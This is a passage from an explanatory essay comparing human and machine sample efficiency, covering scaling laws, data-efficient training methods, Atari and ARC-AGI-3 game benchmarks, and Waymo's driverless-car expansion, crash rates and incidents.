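Patel also argues that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data after pretraining. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. This is a fairer comparison, but it leaves out in-context learning. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes in-context learning as far more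 sample-efficient than training from scratch, but still weak in important ways.

### Sight, hearing and touch

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that including this sensory data would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, a leading model's 10 to 200 trillion tokens would be 100 to 2,000 times as many, a smaller ratio than without the sensory data.

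He replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Yang and colleagues likewise note that blind children acquire language without visual input. Vision probably supplies most of the sensory data, so the total number of bits cannot be the most important factor. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count of the signs they see.

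The abilities of blind people show that sight is not necessary, but a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people about what is happening. Someone who is both deaf and blind can do these things through touch. A text-only model has none of this experience. A modest amount of the right sensory experience could therefore be very useful, even if most of the raw data is redundant. The poor results of BabyLM entries with pictures do not rule this out, because current methods may use pictures badly.

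### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Larger models usually need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain is very large. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a leading model at about 5 trillion weights. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, gives an idea of how much the difference could matter. The best-known one comes from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

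L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, N its number of weights and D its number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and A, B, a and b are fitted numbers. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between size and data would give a lower loss for the same cost. At that point, raising N by 1 per cent and lowering D by 1 per cent leaves the loss unchanged, so

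a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + b/a)·B/D^b. An unlimited number of weights would remove the size term. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss was back where it started. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the model could manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If one synapse counted as one weight, a model only 20 times larger would match the brain, and it would need about 4.5 times less data. Even a factor of 8.5 would reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold.

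The factor is larger for models that are not compute-optimal. The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per weight, but developers often train smaller models on as many as 2,000 per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has 100 times more tokens per weight than is optimal for its training compute, the same formula implies that a model of unlimited size could match it with about 200 times less data. By Patel's own estimates, the largest models have 5 trillion weights and are trained on up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is much closer to the optimum.

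There is also little reason to trust the formula so far outside the range of the data used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues used models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A learner with 100 trillion weights and 200 million words is far outside both ranges.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on just 200 million tokens, with many passes through the text. According to the formula, a bigger model always has a lower loss, but with standard settings a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. With much stronger regularisation, larger models did better again, and the exponent a came out at 1.02 instead of 0.34. The exponents evidently depend on the training method, so a brain that learns in a different way need not follow the Chinchilla curve.

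The derivation does support the narrower claim that making today's models bigger, while training them in the same way, would probably not bring them close to human sample efficiency. Kim and colleagues' results also support this. They estimate that, even with strong regularisation, the loss on 200 million tokens levels off as model size increases.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Developers have usually had plenty of text, so they had little reason to extract as much as possible from each page. Kim and colleagues tried to do so, assuming that data was scarce and computing power unlimited. They repeated the text 8 to 16 times and raised weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). The table shows how much more data their standard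 method would need to do equally well.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saved |
|---|---|
| Repetition and strong weight decay, one model with 1.4 billion weights | 2.1-fold |
| The same with unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.3-fold |
| Five models with 1.4 billion weights each, averaged | 3.75-fold |
| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 5.2-fold |

The standard method was a strong baseline because it also used repetition and the best model size the researchers could find. Their fitted curves suggest that the savings would stay about the same with more text, but they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

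Combining networks did not help on Shah and colleagues' artificial data, where every network had learned the same easy cue. Text seems to be different. Kim and colleagues suggest that it contains many useful features, and that each model happens to learn only some of them.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but synthetic text can transfer most of its benefit to a single model. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate new text, then trained one small model on a mix of this and the original text. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. More surprisingly, a model trained on real text mixed with text from one earlier model of the same size did better than that earlier model.

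Their largest gain came from training a pretrained model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens of this text, averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, the single model used the original training settings, and better settings alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent. A well-tuned model trained on all 73 billion tokens might have made the saving look much smaller.

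Extra computation can also help without making a model larger. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, passed each token through the same block of weights 16 or 24 times instead of through a stack of different blocks. This adds computation but few weights that could memorise the text. When trained on 10 million words, the recursive model scored 71.0 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 70.1 for the best ordinary model. With 100 million words, it scored 80.7 compared with 79.7, with a third as many weights. Repeating the block more than 16 times slightly lowered the smaller recursive model's average over three tests.

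In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried to give models useful biases by training them on piano music, artificial grammars or simple grid patterns before any language. The best of these models reached the ordinary model's final loss with about 60 per cent as many tokens, counting the non-language ones. But they did not do consistently better on tests of language, and extra English text worked better than any of the substitutes.

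These methods save a useful amount of data, but the gap is a factor of tens of thousands or more. Even a true 17.5-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 2,900-fold. The gains also don't simply multiply, because several of the methods reduce the same overfitting.

### Does the gap matter if many people share the cost?

A person's education benefits mainly that person, who can do only one job at a time, but developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as they like. Patel therefore thinks that inefficient training can still be very profitable, because companies can spread its cost over billions of sessions. Suppose teaching a model a skill costs $100 million. If people use the skill a billion times, that is 10 cents per use, but if they use it only 10,000 times, the cost rises to $10,000 per use, and hiring a person may be cheaper.

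How much the gap matters therefore depends on how much of people's work consists of common tasks, which Patel expects companies to cover by collecting examples and training models on them. But many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems very unlike those in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Forethought treats weak sample efficiency and weak generalisation as closely linked, since both make a system worse where data is scarce. The essay's main example is AI research. Models' extensive knowledge of transformers comes from the millions of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about them. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such writing would exist, and they might understand it less well than they understood transformers. They could write their own training material, but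 this would take time and computing power.

The essay's author still expects such problems only to slow progress, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time that a rapid, AI-driven improvement in software would take. The main reason is that AI researchers could look for a more efficient learning algorithm, through better training, in-context learning, synthetic data or an entirely new approach. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible. Learning algorithms also transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind the game-playing program AlphaZero learned both.

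That argument assumes that AI systems can solve sample efficiency before they are sample-efficient themselves. Patel leaves open whether they can, and doubts that training efficiency has improved much in recent years. Forethought also says it is unclear how much it has improved. Human brains show that a solution exists, but not how hard it is to find.

Forethought estimates that if someone did find it, 1,000 people in a given job could record more than 300 years of experience in four months, enough to train a system that learned as efficiently as a person. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the system would have to learn by watching the only person who has them. There would also be few other users to share the cost of training.

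## Learning an unfamiliar game: people compared with AI agents

A new game allows a cleaner comparison between people and machines than vocabulary does, because researchers can give both the same game and measure how much each has to play before it can win. Atari 100k, a standard test of this kind, uses 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent starts each game with random weights and may make 100,000 moves. Each move lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the agent gets a little under two hours of play per game. The human testers who set the reference scores had practised for about as long.

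The score puts a random player at 0 and the human tester at 1:

score = (agent's points − random player's points) / (tester's points − random player's points)

If random moves earn 200 points, the tester 1,200 and the agent 1,700, the agent's score is 1.5.

### Practising inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the strongest agents on this test. It uses three networks to learn a model of the game and plan with it. An encoder turns the screen into a list of numbers. A predictor uses that list and a possible move to predict the next list and any points the move will earn. An evaluator estimates which moves are promising and how many points will follow.

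Before each real move, the agent uses the predictor to try out many sequences of moves and the evaluator to judge where they lead. This search usually finds a better move than the evaluator would suggest alone, so training adjusts the evaluator to match the search's results. Training also compares each predicted list with the one the encoder computes from the real next screen, so the agent can learn from every move, even when the game awards no points. Recordings from early in training show the agent playing less skilfully, so it searches again with its current model to re-estimate how many points could have followed.

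EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean is higher because in a few games, such as Breakout, fast and exact play earns many times the tester's points. A median above 1 means that the agent beat the tester in at least half of the games. People were still far ahead in other games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Private Eye. In Private Eye, a detective has to find objects across a large city and return them, so an agent that starts by moving at random rarely earns a reward to learn from.

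Imagined play reduces the real experience needed, but not the computation. If the agent tried 30 imagined moves before each real one, it would compute 3 million imagined moves in two hours of play, in addition to those used in training.

The agent began its two hours of play with no experience, while the tester already had a lifetime of seeing, moving and probably playing other games. Measured by hours of play alone, the agent is more sample-efficient than a person at many of the games, which is a good reason to doubt that deep learning always needs far more data than people do. But the agent has to start again from random weights for each new game, whereas a person gets better at new games by playing old ones.

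### Taking away what people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much people's earlier knowledge helps them learn an unfamiliar game. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies and spikes to reach a goal. People usually finished it in under two minutes.

The researchers then redrew the game without changing its rules or layout. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable pictures, so a player could not tell a ladder from a spike by looking. Other versions disguised which parts of the screen were objects, which surfaces could support the player, or which things were of the same kind. People were slowed more by not knowing which parts of the screen were objects than by not knowing what the objects were. When the researchers removed all these cues, the average time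 rose to over 20 minutes. An agent trained from scratch did about equally well on a simple game after its pictures were changed, since it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

Familiar cues therefore made people more than ten times as fast, although some of the delay may have occurred because a cluttered screen is harder to see as well as harder to interpret. The experiment also does not show why people could still finish the game in about 20 minutes. They knew that keys move something on the screen, that the same move usually has the same effect, and that a game has a goal. They may also learn faster than the agents of the time did, but the experiment cannot isolate this because redrawing a game cannot remove all of a player's prior knowledge.

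### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that removes many of the same cues for both people and machines. Its 135 small games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The games still rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals, so a player can use the kind of knowledge about objects that mattered most in Dubey and colleagues' experiment.

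The player sees the grid and learns which keys are available, but has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. The grid changes only after a move, so fast reactions do not help. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine more of its rules. The foundation checked that random moves would solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed exceptions for the easy first levels.

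The score depends on the number of moves. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the agent took, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

With a baseline of 20 moves, an agent that takes 20 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 per cent. The agent has to stop after five times the baseline number of moves. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three can therefore score at most 40 per cent.

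An agent can therefore get a very low total even if it solved some levels. For example, one that solved only the first of five levels in every game, using 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline, would score about 0.5 per cent.

### What the human baseline measures

To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, once and without instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, which is what it means when it says people can solve 100 per cent of the games.

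Most people could not solve every ARC-AGI-3 game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. In total, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) succeeded.

The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, an agent that scores 100 per cent has done much better than a typical visitor to the testing centre. An earlier version of the scoring used the second-best player's number of moves, a harder standard, but ARC Prize dropped it because one lucky choice could decide who came second.

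### From below 1 per cent to 100

Agents without large language models had some early success. In a 2025 preview contest on three hidden games, the winner scored 12.58 per cent. It used a small convolutional network and reinforcement learning to predict which moves would change the screen. The foundation describes this as an informed search, in which the agent explored as many moves as possible so that it might come across a winning combination.

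The full test was harder, and the foundation changed the scoring. When the test was released in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent later that month. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and is the subject of ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) summarises them in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table shows scores on private games through two kinds of interface between the model and the game.

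| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard interface | Provider's own interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A model can do well on older puzzles and still do badly on these games. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, the solver sees a few examples of one grid being turned into another and must then change a new grid in the same way. Inkling 2 Small, a model released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on those puzzles but 2.6 per cent on the games. Finding out a game's rules and goal by exploring is evidently a different skill from working out a rule from examples chosen by someone else.

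### Remembering one's own reasoning

The two interfaces differ in what they keep from earlier turns. The standard one carries the model's written reply over to the next turn, but not its private reasoning. It also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds a fixed length. The model may have to rediscover anything it has not written down.

The provider's interface keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. It also condenses old material instead of deleting it, which developers call compaction. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on this interface, compared with 35.2 per cent on the standard one.

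OpenAI had argued for such a change before GPT-6 came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use the same approach for every company to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

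The standard interface is better for comparing models with each other, because they all work under the same conditions, but the provider's interface is better for comparing a model with a person, because people in the testing centre did not forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a system with general intelligence should be able to manage with the standard interface.

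Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe another way that software around a model can help. Their system, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program. Schema compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game so far, has the model correct any mistakes, and uses the program to plan. EfficientZero V2 also plans with a learned model of the game, but it has to adjust its weights gradually, whereas the language model in Schema can rewrite its readable program after a single wrong prediction.

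Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games to 95.4 per cent without changing the model's weights, so the model already had much of the ability in July. However, the public games are easier, and the experiment allowed a second attempt at games with low scores and kept the better result. Other software built around a few known games has failed on new ones. One system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

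### Fewer moves, but more computation

With the provider's interface and the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Leading models tend either to fail to learn how a game works or to learn it and play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after agents could finish the games, because agents might need to explore much more.

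The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during play suggest how it managed this. It invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. In one game, it listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms and the order in which to extend or retract them. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs to find paths through a maze and predict where guards would move.

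A count of moves leaves out the work done between them. People could also think between moves, but they had about 20 minutes per game and could not run code. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. As with EfficientZero V2's imagined play, the agent uses more computation so that it needs less experience. This is worthwhile when experience is expensive or dangerous to gather, but not when trying something costs almost nothing.

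### Learning in context and learning in weights

GPT-6 Astra's weights do not change while it plays, so it can learn about a particular game only from the moves and notes in its input. The result therefore concerns in-context learning and does not show that the model's training was efficient.

| Learner | Before the game | During the game |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Random weights | Up to two hours of play, learned in its weights |
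| GPT-6 Astra | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Usually fewer moves than the human baseline, learned in context |
| Person | Evolution and a lifetime of experience | A median of 8 minutes for a successful attempt |

The first row covers Atari games and the others cover ARC-AGI-3, so the table does not rank the learners. GPT-6 Astra usually needs less experience of the new game than people do, but its earlier training used vastly more data than people receive (see the previous section).

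Small networks trained from scratch give some idea of what the earlier training contributes. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a transformer without pretraining for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles from the first tests in the series. It solved 44 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while GPT-6 scored 98.5 and 95.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because Vakde's figures come from public puzzles, but the difference on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is very large.

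The earlier training might also have included similar tasks. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, either by accident or on purpose. Each puzzle in those tests is a grid of numbers, and each number stands for a colour. In a check of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not explain which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, until the training data covers nearly everything the test might contain.

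The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the 135 games private and making them unlike the public ones. It also checked pairs of games, treating them as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. These measures make it unlikely that a model could succeed by remembering a solution, but they don't rule out training on thousands of other invented games, which could teach a general method for exploring games. People who have played many video games have a similar advantage.

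Such a method can work without any training on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the 2026 competition, in which an open language model tried a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files to read later. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, and one of the selected entries switched to weights from further reinforcement learning after six hours.

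### Has the gap closed?

On one reading, the gap between people and machines in learning new tasks has closed. Neither the people nor the models had seen the games, both received the same information, and by November the best models needed fewer moves. This reading treats a model's pretraining as background, like a person's earlier learning. Progress also extended beyond games. ARC Prize's organisers say the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, call on similar abilities, such as planning and exploration.

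On the other reading, the gap has closed only in small worlds with fixed rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, each level has a definite end, and the whole world fits on a grid. ARC Prize stresses that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. Mathematics is far larger, but it also has exact rules, and a computer can check a finished proof. The foundation argued in its paper that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers.

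AI research has less definite rules than a game, since experimental results can be noisy or misleading. A game shows whether a level is complete, but a model that mistakenly identifies a training method as better may get no clear sign of the error.

A researcher could test this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people developed recently and the models had not seen. Failure would support the narrower reading, but not decisively, because inventing a training method is also hard for people. ARC Prize compared models with members of the public who had a few minutes for each game, and presumably few of those people could invent one.

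The two readings differ on tasks that are unfamiliar and hard to check. A fair test would need a task that appeared after the model's training, and people who attempted it with the same information and a similar amount of practice. Games are convenient because developers can invent new ones. It is much harder to invent a new profession, or to judge after a few hours who has learned it best. The foundation hopes to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. The test will include tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

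## Driverless cars in new cities

In driving, unlike in the games of the previous section, the same action can have different effects on different days, and a mistake can injure someone. Driving is also often used to show how much faster people learn than machines. Dwarkesh Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. In *Learning From Observation*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compares the same 20 hours with hundreds of thousands of hours for systems that imitate drivers and millions for reinforcement learning.

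### A teenager's practice and a fleet's mileage

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong about the views of AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, while Tesla customers' cars have driven 10 billion miles with a person supervising.

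The table converts these miles to hours at 25 miles an hour. It counts "billions" as two billion and assumes that a teenager has had 30 hours of driving practice and 80,000 waking hours.

| Miles | Hours | Per hour of driving practice | Per waking hour up to age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless (271.3 million) | 10.9 million | 360,000 | 140 |
| Waymo, simulated (2 billion) | 80 million | 2.7 million | 1,000 |
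| Tesla, supervised (10 billion) | 400 million | 13 million | 5,000 |

Patel's estimate fits the last two rows, but Waymo's road miles alone give a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. Mileage is also a poor measure of training data. Waymo had already trained its software before sending cars out without drivers, and another quiet mile on a familiar street adds little. Most of a teenager's waking hours also have nothing to do with roads, although teenagers do learn during them that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the street.

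The two learners also have to meet different standards. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 fatal or serious-injury crashes per million miles. An equally dangerous system would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 14.3 million miles without such a crash, because e^(−0.21 × 14.3) is about 0.05. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident of beating the human rate therefore needs about 14 million miles with no serious crash, whereas the teenager practises for about 750 miles. Examiners can license people after a short test because they already know roughly how people who pass it will drive, but nobody knows this about a new kind of software.

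A car can learn a small part of driving very quickly. NVIDIA's *Teaching a Self-Driving Car to Follow a Lane in Under 20 Minutes* (2018) describes a team that found good training settings in a simulator, then used reinforcement learning to train a car on a private road. The car's reward depended only on its speed and on how long it drove before the person on board took over. But lane-following is the easy part, and most of the miles are needed for everything else that can happen on a road.

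### The small computer in the car

The LessWrong essay attributes much of the gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, or about 3,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses by Patel's count. By the Chinchilla formula, making a network 3,000 times smaller would multiply the part of its loss caused by limited size by about 15, and no amount of data would remove that part. Developers can train and simulate with huge networks in a data centre, but the network that steers has to fit in the car's memory.

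The formula describes text, so the figure of 15 is only an illustration. Waymo's low crash rates, described below, also show that a car's onboard computer can already drive well on ordinary streets. A network's small size may matter more in rare situations, where a larger one might have room for knowledge that is rarely needed.

Waymo's simulator is a learned model that generates the camera and laser readings a car would receive. Waymo therefore already uses imagined practice, as EfficientZero V2 does in Atari games, but still needs a great deal of data. This rules out a lack of imagined practice as the explanation for that need.

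Byrnes accepts that a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice and Waymo's training data are not comparable, because the teenager has lived for years before learning to drive. To make the comparison fair, he imagines developers giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. In his view, no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, since this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

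The essayist replied that there was a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. He said it might be too big for a car, because it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's hardware. He agreed that some ideas are still missing, including how to learn a model of the world that transfers well to new tasks.

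Byrnes's inference from the absence of such a system is weaker than it looks, because a method could exist but cost too much to try. But the reply still supports most of his point, because even its optimistic forecast of two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as long as a teenager's 30 hours.

### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo maps the streets of a new city before its software drives there, giving the software a record of permanent features such as lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. It then runs trials on closed courses and phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In the early phases a trained driver sits at the wheel. By November 2026 the service covered 15 American cities.

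The cars may drive only within an operational design domain, a defined set of areas, road types and conditions. A service that opens in a city therefore may not cover all its roads. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists only five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. When the software is uncertain, a car can send a request to a remote assistant, who gives information or advice. Waymo also updates the software of the whole fleet, so improvements based on driving in one city can reach all the others.

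Regulators also have to decide how much experience carries over. California required companies to attest to road experience in the state before carrying passengers, and its Public Utilities Commission asked whether they should do so again when they change their operating domain, such as by adding freeways. Waymo (2026) argued in a January filing that attestation makes sense for newcomers but not for expansions by a company whose cars already have the experience. Waymo's record on ordinary streets supports this argument much better than its record on freeways does.

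### Crash rates in five cities

Waymo publishes crash rates for the cities where it has driven enough miles to compare them with human drivers' rates. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
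| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's results in Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven least, are similar to those in the other cities, so ordinary driving skills seem to have transferred. The table cannot show how much of this performance came from what the cars had learned elsewhere and how much came from local mapping and testing.

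Waymo had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, Waymo's true average could plausibly be as high as 8.8, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure. The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

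An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. With almost five times as many miles, the figures are 93 and 96 per cent. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

The human rates come from police records for the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and other researchers can check the counts against public crash reports.

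The comparison has other limits. It excludes freeways, none of the five cities gets much snow, and the human rates are not adjusted for time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the result does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars use only mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

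Waymo can also take its cars off the road in bad conditions, when many people still drive. This is a safety advantage, but it means that the low crash rates apply only to the conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. Crash rates also exclude illegal manoeuvres and blocked streets that hurt nobody, which make up much of what has gone wrong.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to stop for one.

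Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The police issued 12 citations between September and November, but nobody was hit.

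Waymo attributes the problem to a software conflict between a feature that its engineers had built in deliberately and a new way of making predictions. The predictions may have come from a trained network, but nothing in the report indicates that the network had learned to rely on a spurious regularity. The trouble began with an update, so an unfamiliar city was not the cause. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for the bus took priority, and finished updating the cars on 17 November.

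In another incident, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. A person in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

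NHTSA is now examining whether the 2025 update fixed the problem. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The cause of the later incidents may therefore differ from the one Waymo identified, as it evidently did in Austin.

### The San Francisco power cut

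On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance and wait for the answer before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

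At about 5 pm, the cars began to send far more requests for help than usual. A queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the cars send 14. After half an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach a person. The stationary cars also hold up traffic, which can cause other cars to need help.

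Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that at least one emergency worker waited on hold for 53 minutes.

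Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since the cars could usually recognise a dark signal and had a rule for handling it. Remote assistance had worked while cars needed help at different times, but the power cut made many need it at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately.

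Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests.

### Preparing for unfamiliar conditions

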